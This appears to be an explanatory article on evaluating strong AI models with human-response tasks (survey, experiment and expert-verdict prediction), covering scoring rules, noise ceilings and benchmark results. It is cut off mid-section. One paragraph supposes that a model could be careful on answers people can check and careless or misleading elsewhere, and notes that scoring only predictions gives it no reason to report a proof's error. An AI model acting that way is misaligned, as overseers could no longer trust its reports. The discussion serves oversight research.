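# Evaluating strong AI models on tasks whose correct answer is a human response

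## What is a task whose correct answer is a human response, and why set one to a strong model?

A human-response task is a test in which an AI model predicts what a specified person or group says, chooses or concludes. The correct answer is, by definition, the response those people give. Social scientists use such predictions to try out surveys and experiments cheaply. The tasks are also useful for evaluating strong AI models, because evaluators can get the correct answer by asking the people concerned, even if the model is far more capable than any human.

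Most of these models are language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering, which makes it a post-trained model. This further training matters for predicting people because it rewards replies that annotators judge helpful or socially desirable. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* that this favours the most common view over minority ones.

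### The shortage of correct answers

Testing a model requires ground truth, meaning correct answers to compare the model's answers with. For school exams and most programming exercises, somebody knows the answer or can check it by running the code. But very few people can supply correct answers for a growing share of what the strongest models do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

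A case from physics shows how few people may be competent to judge an answer. In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five experts an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The proof was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. As Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, but the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Besides the Lean version, 1,147 pages were still awaiting release in early November, according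 to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates the difficulty with two lines of code. They seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and every exponent *n* of at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A mathematician who knows Lean can spot this by reading the two lines. But a reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm what the theorem states in the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean. The post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the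 exceptional cases in the classification. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem.

Scalable oversight studies how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, and it has several ways to evaluate a system when the correct answer is unknown. One is to look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* detects a chess engine's mistakes by finding equivalent positions to which it gives opposing valuations. Another is to use partial labels from narrow experts. *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) estimates a model's accuracy from statements such as a cardiologist's that a case has nothing to do with cardiology, even when the cardiologist cannot name the disease. Human-response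 tasks avoid the problem by asking a question whose correct answer is how people respond.

### The four usual targets

The narrowest target is one person's choice. Ye and colleagues trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and the results of experiments. In one example item, the model sees how a respondent to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, answered questions about family and work. It must then predict how the same respondent rated cheating on taxes, on a scale from A (never justifiable) to J (always justifiable). The respondent chose A, so A is the correct answer regardless of the model's own view of tax evasion.

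More often the target is a population's distribution of answers. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 existing datasets of human answers into a single test of this kind. One item, from surveys of a representative American sample, asks how people would describe their household's finances. The options run from living comfortably to not having enough for basic expenses, and also include refusing to answer. The model has to predict what share of people picks each option. *SimBench* takes a base model's prediction directly from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. Post-trained models write out percentages instead, which works much better for them.

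Another *SimBench* item shows how far the human response can lie from the answer to the question as posed. Participants choose between two gambling machines and receive a tenth of their winnings as a bonus, with losses counted as zero. Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 otherwise. Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 otherwise. The average payouts are:

- Machine A: 0.95 × 26 − 0.05 × 1 = $24.65
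- Machine B: 0.95 × 21 + 0.05 × 23 = $21.10

A model should answer A if asked which machine pays more on average, but if asked what American crowd workers choose, it should give the percentage who pick A. An answer of "100%" is wrong if some workers prefer the machine that always pays. The dataset averages only about 17 responses per question, so the recorded percentage is a rough estimate of what the wider group would do. Limits like this create a noise ceiling, a score that no predictor can exceed.

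In another kind of task, the model must predict the effect measured in an experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to two or more conditions, ask them all the same questions, and compare the groups. Ye and colleagues give the example of a workplace negotiation described in two different ways, where the effect is the difference the description makes to people's answers. Psychologists often express an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If the averages on a seven-point scale are 5.0 and 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.0, *d* is 0.5. A model could predict both averages a full point too high and still get the effect exactly right. It could also predict each group's answers fairly well but get the direction of the effect wrong, since the effect is usually small compared with the spread of individual answers.

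The remaining target is an expert's verdict. The Yang–Mills review would have made a good test item. The model would be given OpenAI's first formal theorem and the claim the company announced, then asked whether the committee would judge that the theorem establishes the claim. The correct answer is no, because the committee concluded that it does not. Expert verdicts are far scarcer than survey answers. This one took five specialists weeks of work, which is why some researchers hope predicted verdicts could replace part of the labour.

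In all four cases, the definition requires a *specified* person or group. "Which joke do people find funnier?" has no definite answer unless we specify which people. The joke ratings in *SimBench* come from 7,669 volunteers who chose to use a joke-recommendation website called Jester, and the model is given this information. A model that perfectly predicted the average American's taste might still do badly on that item. The task must also specify the question's wording and the date, because people answer differently when either changes.

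### Constitutive and evidential responses

A human response is constitutive when it is itself the fact in question, and evidential when it is only evidence of a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone says. The value of predicting a response correctly depends on which kind it is.

Suppose that 620 of 1,000 users of the Jester site find one joke funnier than another. If an evaluator asks a model what share of these users find the first joke funnier, the correct answer is 62%. There is no further fact that the users could have overlooked, and a professional comedian who prefers the second joke just has different taste.

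Suppose ten mathematicians read a proof and eight accept it. A model that predicted this split gets full marks on the human-response task. But the proof is correct only if each step follows from the ones before, and eight mathematicians can miss the same sign error. (Xena notes that a sign error has already led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which had Lean code.) A strong enough model could find the error and also foresee that most of the panel will miss it. It would then be right to predict that eight will accept the proof, even though the proof is wrong. An evaluator who scores only the prediction gives the model no reason to mention the error. A high score is good evidence that the model understands the panel, but how much it shows about the proof depends on the panel's reliability, which is in doubt for the proofs that most need checking.

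The same thing happens on a small scale with general-knowledge questions. In one *SimBench* dataset, crowd workers choose which pair of words is related in the way that "letter" is related to "word". The options are "page : book" and three worse pairs. The analogy is easy to solve, but predicting the workers' answers requires estimating how many of them get it wrong and which wrong options they choose. A model that puts all its probability on the right pair will lose points whenever some workers erred.

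Many responses are constitutive for one question and evidential for another. For example, a personality test in the same collection includes the statement "I am always prepared". Agreeing with it settles how a person describes himself or herself, but is only evidence of how often that person is actually prepared. Moral dilemmas are harder to classify. Thousands of people have told a research website whether a bystander should divert a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. Their answers settle what they judge the bystander should do. Philosophers have long disputed whether there is a further fact about what the bystander should do, about which those people could be wrong, and no survey will resolve that dispute.

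Even for preferences, the clearest constitutive case, the label depends on what the evaluator wants to know. People's quick answers are the correct answers if the question is what they choose when asked on the spot, but they are only evidence, and quite possibly poor evidence, of what the same people would endorse after a week of reading and argument. The evaluator should therefore fix the question before collecting any responses.

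### What an anchor is meant to do

An anchor is a task whose answers people can check, used as a fixed reference point for judging a model whose other work they cannot check. For example, a laboratory might have a new model that writes proofs and research plans that no one on the staff can fully assess. Every month, the staff also ask it to predict the results of a survey that nobody has run yet, then run the survey and score the prediction. If the scores fall sharply after a change in training, the staff have found a problem using a measurement they can trust. They would also like to draw conclusions about the proofs and plans, but doing so depends on three separate claims.

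**The answer stays checkable as models get stronger.** Surveying a thousand people costs about the same whether the model predicting their answers is weak or strong, whereas more difficult proofs tend to take more work to check. Even with a very good predictor, someone has to keep asking at least some people, to confirm that its forecasts are accurate and remain so as views change. The claim looks strong for constitutive responses, but for evidential ones only the verdict stays checkable, and the fact behind it may be as inaccessible as ever.

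**The task stays hard.** An anchor is of little use for comparing strong models once they all reach the best attainable score. That score is below perfect because people are inconsistent and samples are finite, and a model at this noise ceiling could become much more capable without scoring higher. Measurements are needed to show how close current models are to the ceiling and whether greater general ability still brings them closer.

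**Success is evidence about how a model will behave on other tasks.** The case for using these tasks depends mostly on this claim, which combines two inferences. The first is about ability, that a model that predicts people well is probably good at other difficult things. The second is about candour, that a model that reports its real expectations about a survey will also report its real opinion of a proof. Evidence for the first inference does not support the second. A model that could tell which of its answers people can check might be careful with those, including survey predictions, and careless or misleading elsewhere.

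Some of the three claims can be true of a task while others are false. Anyone can check a prediction of a fair coin toss, and no model can be right more than half the time in the long run, but we learn nothing about the model from its record. Long multiplication is just as easy to check but stopped being hard for computers decades ago. A new proof of a famous conjecture may be very hard to produce and very informative about a model's ability, but almost nobody can check it. Later sections therefore test each claim on its own evidence. The last claim needs different arguments for the two kinds of response. If the evaluator wants to know what people prefer, predicting their responses is already the task of interest, so little has to carry over to other tasks. If the evaluator wants to know whether a proof is correct, the model's knowledge of the panel must be connected in some way to the mathematics.

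## How is a prediction of people scored, and what is the highest score possible?

Suppose 700 of 1,000 people answer yes to a question. One model predicted that everyone would say yes, while another gave each person a 70% chance of saying yes. The scoring method determines whether the second model did better, and also the best score any model could have achieved.

### Scoring a single answer

Accuracy is the share of answers that a model predicts correctly. The model that predicted yes for everyone has an accuracy of 70%. The other model also scores 70% if the evaluator counts the likelier option as its answer. Under the same rule, so would a model that reported a 51% or 99% chance of yes. Accuracy rewards a model for predicting the most common answer, but not for correctly estimating how common it is.

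Other scores use the probabilities themselves. The log score, also known as log loss or negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. A model that gave the chosen answer 70% scores 0.36 nats and one that gave it 10% scores 2.30 nats, so lower is better. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the reported probability of yes and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

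The table shows a model's expected score if 70% of people say yes. The last column shows a tempting alternative, a "simple penalty" equal to the probability the model gave to the answer the person did not choose.

| Reported chance of yes | Log loss | Brier score | Simple penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.34 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.300 | 0.30 |

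The log and Brier scores are lowest when the model reports the true figure, 70%. The simple penalty is lowest when the model reports 100%, so a model trained to minimise that penalty would learn to report 100% for any answer it expected a majority to give.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. According to *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026), the main purpose of such rules in forecasting is to give people a reason to reveal what they really believe. In the table, exaggerating from 70% to 90% lowers a forecaster's expected score by 0.15 nats. An evaluator needs a rule of this kind to treat a model's stated probability as what it actually expects. A common way of training reasoning models, described in *Beyond Binary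 Rewards* (2025), instead gives the model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. When the task is to predict people, that reward measures only accuracy, so it gives the model no reason to learn how divided they are.

All strictly proper rules favour the same report, but they differ in how heavily they penalise particular errors. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) examines this difference. Suppose 2% of people hold an unusual view and a model predicts 0.1%. On another question, opinion is evenly divided and the model predicts 52%. The Brier score penalises these errors about equally because both are about two percentage points. The log score penalises the first roughly fifty times more because the model gave almost no probability to a view that some people hold. An evaluator who cares about rare answers should prefer the log score, though a single answer that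 the model considered almost impossible can dominate the average.

### Scoring a population's answers

When the target is a population's distribution of answers, an evaluator can use total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares for each option. If the actual shares are P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the model predicts Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1. The TVD is therefore 0.1, which means the prediction puts a tenth of the population on the wrong option.

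A TVD of 0.1 may be good on one question and poor on another. Hu and colleagues therefore base the *SimBench* score on a comparison with U, a guess that gives every option the same share:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

In the example, U gives each option one third. The differences between P and U are 0.267, 0.033 and 0.233, so TVD(P, U) is 0.267. The score is 100 × (1 − 0.1/0.267) = 62.5, which means the prediction closes 62.5% of the gap between an even guess and people's actual responses. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction worse than the even guess scores below zero. The best model Hu and colleagues tested averaged 40.8.

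This formula can give a good prediction a very low score when people are almost evenly divided. If their answers are (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), the even guess is off by only 0.0067. A model that predicts (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) is off by only 0.02, but it scores −200. If people are exactly evenly divided, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues avoid both problems by dividing by the average of TVD(P, U) over all the questions in the dataset. With an average of 0.25, the same prediction would score 92.

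This makes scores on single questions harder to interpret, though the score for a whole dataset keeps its meaning. An even guess now scores zero only on average across the dataset. With the same average of 0.25, it would get 97 on the question just described, but −151 on a question where people split 96:2:2.

TVD is not a proper scoring rule when a model is unsure what the shares will be. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that 90% of people will say yes, and a 40% chance that only 10% will. Its expected share is 58%, and reporting 58% gives the best expected log or Brier score. But reporting 90% gives the best expected TVD, so TVD rewards reporting the most likely scenario instead of the expected share. TVD also ignores the order of the options. On a satisfaction scale, predicting "satisfied" for people who are "very satisfied" adds as much to TVD as predicting "very dissatisfied".

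### Scoring the effect of an experiment

For experiments, researchers often report the correlation between predicted and measured effects. Correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the results, regardless of their size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every prediction is double the measured effect. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments correlated strongly with the measured effects but systematically overestimated them. Such predictions could help a campaign choose the most persuasive of ten messages, but not decide whether that message is worth its cost.

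A correlation can also come mostly from predicting the direction of differences correctly, rather than their size. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer new survey questions as each of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents who had taken the previous year's survey. They compared the model's answers with what residents said when the new survey ran. Across 21 questions, the predicted differences between Black and White residents had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the real ones. (A rank correlation compares only the order of the values.) When the researchers ranked the questions by the size of the difference, ignoring its direction, the correlation fell to −0.05. The model could often predict which group would give higher answers, but not which questions would show the largest differences.

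A good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on another. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), changes that brought simulated people's answers closer to real ones sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared 20 models and found that general-purpose models were better at predicting a population's average but underestimated how much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data preserved more of that diversity. An evaluator who reports a single number should therefore choose the measure that matches the intended use, and choose it before seeing the results.

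### Where the noise ceiling comes from

A model cannot predict differences between people that its information does not reveal. If 70% of people say yes and the model has no information that separates them from the rest, its accuracy cannot exceed 70% in the long run. Its best expected log loss is the entropy of the answers, a standard measure of uncertainty, which here is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61 nats. Always reporting 50%, which uses no information about the answers, gives a log loss of 0.69 nats, only 0.08 nats worse than the best possible forecast. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) sets out the general result that each strictly proper scoring rule has a matching measure of uncertainty, which for the Brier score is called Gini impurity.

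More information about the respondents can raise the noise ceiling on one score and leave it unchanged on another. Suppose half the respondents to a yes-or-no question own their homes and 90% of them say yes, while the other half rent and 50% of them say yes. Overall, 70% say yes, so a model with no information about individual respondents can expect at most 70% accuracy, by always predicting yes. A model given each respondent's housing status can expect to be right about 90% of the owners and 50% of the renters, which also averages 70%. But its best expected log loss falls from 0.61 to 0.51 nats, where lower is better, because it can give "yes" a probability of 90% for owners and 50% for renters instead of 70% for everyone. A noise ceiling therefore depends on the question, the score and the information available to the model.

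Sampling error adds to the noise when the target is a population. A survey of *n* people estimates a share *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Near 50%, this is 5 percentage points with 100 respondents and about 1.6 points with 1,000. A model that predicted the population's true share exactly would still miss the survey result by about that much. Estimated effects are noisier because they are differences between two estimates. If researchers divide 1,000 people equally between two conditions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, which is larger than many effects worth studying.

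When few people answer each question, the highest achievable score can be far below 100. The *SimBench* dataset of gambling choices averages 17 responses per question. If the population were evenly divided, the share recorded from a sample that small would typically differ from the true share by about 10 percentage points. If the average TVD(P, U) for that dataset were 0.20, a model with perfect knowledge of the population would score about 51 on such questions. *SimBench* scores do not correct for this, so part of the gap between 40.8 and 100 is due to noise in the human data.

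The remaining noise comes from people who contradict their own earlier answers. Researchers measure this by asking the same people the same questions twice and correlating the two sets of answers. The correlation is called test-retest reliability, and *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives a pooled figure of 0.78 from published human studies. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a survey that most participants repeated after ten days. It treats the resulting correlation as a lower bound on human reliability because some people really change their minds between surveys.

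### Why matching a human retest is not the limit

People's consistency with themselves is not the highest possible score, because a model can beat it. Suppose each person has a usual answer to a yes-or-no question and gives it on 90% of occasions. The person's answers on two occasions agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right 90% of the time, because its predictions would be free of the random slips in people's first answers.

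When predictions are scored by correlation, the highest possible score is the square root of the reliability. This result comes from classical test theory, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses it to set its own ceiling. With a reliability of 0.78, a model that predicted each person's stable opinion perfectly could reach a correlation of about 0.88 with the answers they gave on one day. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) gives a ceiling of 0.90 for predicting differences between societies. By the same rule, about a fifth of the variation in the survey averages (1 − 0.90²) is sampling noise.

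Human performance can be far below the highest possible score. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) covers ratings of how fluently people speak a foreign language. One trained rater's scores correlate at about 0.6 with the consensus of 80 raters, but that consensus is so reliable that a perfect predictor could reach 0.99. A system that scored 0.7 would beat a typical rater and still be far below the maximum.

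Bafna and colleagues estimated reliability for each of their targets by randomly splitting the 1,161 people who took the new survey into halves 1,000 times. They call the correlation between the halves, *r*, the ceiling. They also give a formula, √(2*r*/(1 + *r*)), for the correlation a noise-free prediction could reach with the full sample. The formula is approximate for rank correlations. The third column below applies it to their results.

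| Target, ranked across the new questions | Half against half | Noise-free limit | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| City–county difference | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Black–White difference | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Full-time–unemployed difference | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Conservative–liberal difference | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

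On employment, GPT-4.1 predicted half the respondents about as well as the other half did (0.51 against 0.55). This is weak evidence of success, because each half is noisy and so predicts the other poorly. The noise-free limit is well above 0.57. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained further on the 2024 survey beat the human halves on conservative–liberal differences, correlating at 0.47 with half the respondents, against 0.35 for the other half. All these figures are uncertain because there were only about 20 questions. The 95% interval for the model's correlation on average answers runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

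### What "90% of human reliability" means

Researchers often divide a model's raw score by a measure of human consistency to avoid penalising the model for noise in the data. This test-retest normalisation is reasonable in principle, but the result can sound better than it is, as a study by staff of the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive shows.

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) uses 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated ideas for personal care products. Each survey asked between 150 and 400 people how likely they were to buy one product, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o, playing consumers with the same demographics, then wrote short replies to the same product ideas. The researchers converted each reply into a distribution over the five ratings by measuring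 its similarity to reference statements for each rating. They report that this method achieves 90% of human test-retest reliability.

The 90% measures how well the method reproduces the differences in average rating between products. The raw correlation between simulated and human averages was 0.72, so the simulated averages account for about half of the variation in the human averages (0.72² = 0.52). The normalised figure of 90% is higher because the human averages are noisy. They all lie close to 4.0, so small sampling errors can change the order of the products.

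Nobody in these surveys answered twice, so Maier and colleagues simulated a retest by randomly splitting each survey's participants into two halves and correlating the halves' averages across the 57 products. This measures how closely two groups of different people agree, not whether individuals are consistent. The published figures imply that the correlation between halves was at most about 0.8. If it was 0.8, a noise-free predictor could reach a correlation of √0.8, or 0.89, which is a normalised score of 112% (0.89/0.8). A score of 90% would then be about four-fifths of the real maximum.

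The normalised correlation also doesn't measure whether simulated ratings are distributed like human ratings. Maier and colleagues measured this with a similarity score that is 1 when two distributions are identical. When they asked GPT-4o for a number, it nearly always replied 3, whereas most people chose 4 or 5, so the similarity was only 0.26. But its occasional 2s and 4s matched people's lower and higher ratings of the products often enough to give a normalised correlation of 82%. When they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash no demographic details and converted its written replies into ratings, the similarity was 0.91, but the normalised correlation was 50% with the most favourable set of reference statements and about 16% with all six sets averaged. Since people rated all the products much alike, a model could match the typical distribution without any information about which products they preferred.

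The comparison with a conventional statistical model is more informative than the 90% alone. Maier and colleagues trained that model on half of the surveys, using demographics and basic product features, and tested it on the rest. It scored 65%, while GPT-4o with written replies scored 88% on the same test. GPT-4o was evidently using something in the product descriptions beyond category and price. But the researchers had adjusted the reference statements by hand for these same 57 surveys, so GPT-4o may score lower on other products. And if the company wants to know what will sell, a stated intention to buy is only evidence of that.

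### Completeness: measuring from a baseline to the ceiling

*SimBench* compares a model with a simple baseline but assumes that a perfect score is possible. Test-retest normalisation allows for noise but not for how well a simple guess would have done. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, account for both. They define the completeness of a theory as

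(error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

A theory that predicts no better than the naive rule is 0% complete, and one that captures everything predictable is 100% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table. The table records how people in one part of the data answered each question, and the researchers use it to predict the answers in the rest.

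In one test of how people value gambles, 179 students stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule, which predicts the lottery's average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a well-known account of how people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, had an error of 67.38. The lookup table's error was 65.58. The theory achieved 36.43 of a possible 38.23 points of improvement over the naive rule, so it was 95% complete. Nearly all of the theory's error came from differences between people who had faced the same lottery.

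Another test gave the opposite result. People wrote down strings of eight heads or tails that were meant to look like fair coin flips, and the task was to predict the eighth from the first seven. Always predicting 50% gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The best existing theory reduced this only slightly, to 0.2492, but the lookup table itself only reached 0.2441, so the theory had captured 14% of what was predictable. People's attempts at randomness had a good deal of structure that existing theories had missed.

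Completeness depends on which questions the evaluator includes. A model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, where one move was clearly better against an opponent who chose at random. Completeness also depends on what the predictor knows. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three types according to their choices in five lotteries, which reduced the lookup table's error on other lotteries from 65.58 to 55.45. This raised the highest possible score, but prospect theory, fitted separately to each type, was again close to complete.

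The lookup table estimates the ceiling well only if many people answer each question. When Fudenberg and colleagues used a tenth of the coin-flip data, the table's error was 0.2592, worse than always predicting 50%. An evaluator with so little data would conclude that nothing could be predicted. High completeness can also mean that a theory is flexible enough to fit almost anything, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) pairs it with a measure of how much a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) adds that the original measure scores a theory by its best-fitting version, and proposes averaging over the plausible versions instead. Fitting does not raise a language model's score in this way if the evaluator fixes the model's predictions in advance.

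### What happens when a strong model gets close

Near the ceiling, an evaluator can still use a human-response task to detect that a model has failed, but can hardly tell which of two good models is better. On the 70:30 question, a model that reports the correct 70% and one that reports 50% differ in average log loss by 0.082 nats, and the evaluator needs about 90 responses for that difference to be twice its standard error. If the second model reports 68% instead, the difference is only 0.0009 nats, and the evaluator needs about 8,500 responses. A laboratory that surveys 1,000 people could therefore easily detect that a change in training had ruined a model's predictions, but it could not distinguish the 70% and 68% models on this question.

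Scores that stay flat at the ceiling are therefore little evidence about whether a model is still becoming more capable. A drop in scores is easier to interpret, because noise in the human data affects all models that predict the same responses.

Some targets reach this point much sooner than others. Single yes-or-no answers leave little room for improvement if the model knows almost nothing about the respondent, and there is less room when they are scored by accuracy than by log loss. Predictions of the direction of familiar group differences may also have little room left, judging by GPT-4.1's result on city and county residents. The Baltimore data suggest more room in predicting the average answers to new questions and how much those answers vary. The human measurements there are almost free of noise, and GPT-4.1 fell well short of matching them. That model dates from April 2025, so newer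 ones may have closed part of the gap.

Evaluators can also make it possible for better models to score higher. Surveying more people reduces sampling error, which matters most when predicting the sizes of experimental effects and of differences between groups. Giving the model more information about each respondent makes more of the variation between people predictable in principle. Neither step removes the inconsistency in each person's own answers, but asking the same question several times and averaging the answers reduces it.

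Expert verdicts are the hardest to improve in this way. If eight of ten mathematicians accept a proof, the standard error on that 80% is about 13 points, and there may be no more specialists to ask. One such item is very weak evidence of whether a model that predicted 75% is better than one that predicted 85%. An evaluator would have to collect verdicts on many proofs and score the predictions together, using a proper scoring rule such as the log score.

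## How well do models predict populations, experiments and individuals?

Current models are fairly good at predicting which answers a population prefers and which experimental treatments have the largest effects. They are much worse at predicting how much people disagree and how large the effects are. Two prominent studies on predicting individuals seem to contradict each other. Detailed personal data made a model's predictions much more accurate in one study but made almost no difference in the other.

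### Populations

Researchers often predict a population's answers by simulating its members. They describe a person to a model, ask it to answer a survey as that person would, repeat this for hundreds or thousands of people, and count the answers. They call the simulated person a synthetic respondent, or a digital twin if the description comes from data about one real person.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared samples of digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and gave some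 answers almost unanimously.

Both errors can have the same cause. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and the two groups are the same size. If a model gives every simulated person the most common answer in that person's party, the simulation will show 100% support among Democrats and none among Republicans. The gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 100, but overall support is still 50%, so an evaluator who checks only that figure will find no error.

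*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of distortion by simulating 1,052 American adults who had also answered the questions themselves. The current version of the 2024 study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. When the model knew only people's demographics, the standard deviation of its answers was 70% of the human figure. Its simulated people's attitudes also matched their ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 for the real participants.

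*BehaviorBench* found the same lack of variety on nine tasks drawn from economic games and a personality questionnaire. The predictions of six leading general-purpose models varied 53% to 70% as much as people's responses. Claude Opus 5 had the most accurate averages, which were off from the human averages by 0.26 standard deviations, but the narrowest spread. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, reached 93% of the human spread, but its averages were off by 0.38 standard deviations. Of the 20 models compared, Centaur ranked second at predicting distributions and 18th at predicting individuals.

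Part of the narrow spread arises because researchers ask the model to guess one person's answer at a time. If 70% of people who fit a description say yes, the best single guess for each of them is yes, and a sample built from such guesses is unanimous. A model that could predict the true split accurately could still produce this sample. Asking for the percentages directly, as *SimBench* does with post-trained models, avoids the problem.

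Sampling noise explains little of the best models' error on *BehaviorBench*, so there is plenty of room for better predictions. The benchmark scores distributions by Wasserstein distance, which is how far responses would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the human one. Unlike total variation distance, it penalizes a prediction less for being slightly off than for being far off. The researchers estimated the lowest achievable distance by repeatedly resampling the human data. The best model's distance on each task was, on average, 4.6 times this minimum.

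*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. The twins' averages differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers liken to the error of a survey of about ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the outcomes.

How closely simulated averages match real ones depends on the questions and on how much information the model has about the population. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test that compared simulated and real country averages on the European Social Survey. For the typical question, the correlation was −0.03 when the descriptions of respondents left out their country and 0.52 when they included it. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries.

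### Experiments

Predicting experimental results became a serious possibility with GPT-4. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked two OpenAI models and 119 human experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts, 0.89 for GPT-4's and 0.07 for those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. These figures come from one experiment, so they are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would predict others.

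*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated people's answers in each condition, and the predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as people's forecasts.

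The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It found that the correlation stayed high for studies that had not appeared in print or online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memory of the results cannot explain the success. It also added 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once and together measured 606 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with these effects, but about as well as pooled expert forecasts did. Treatments for the same problem may differ less in their effects than unrelated experiments do, which would make them harder to rank.

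GPT-4 was therefore about as good as experts at ranking effects, but it overestimated their size. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used a single experiment to examine the difference between predicting an effect's direction and predicting its size. In the experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and 244 of them also saw an AI-generated label such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate" with each headline. For each human rating, the researchers gave three models a prompt describing the participant, the headline and any label, and asked for a rating. They analysed the models' ratings exactly as they had the human ones.

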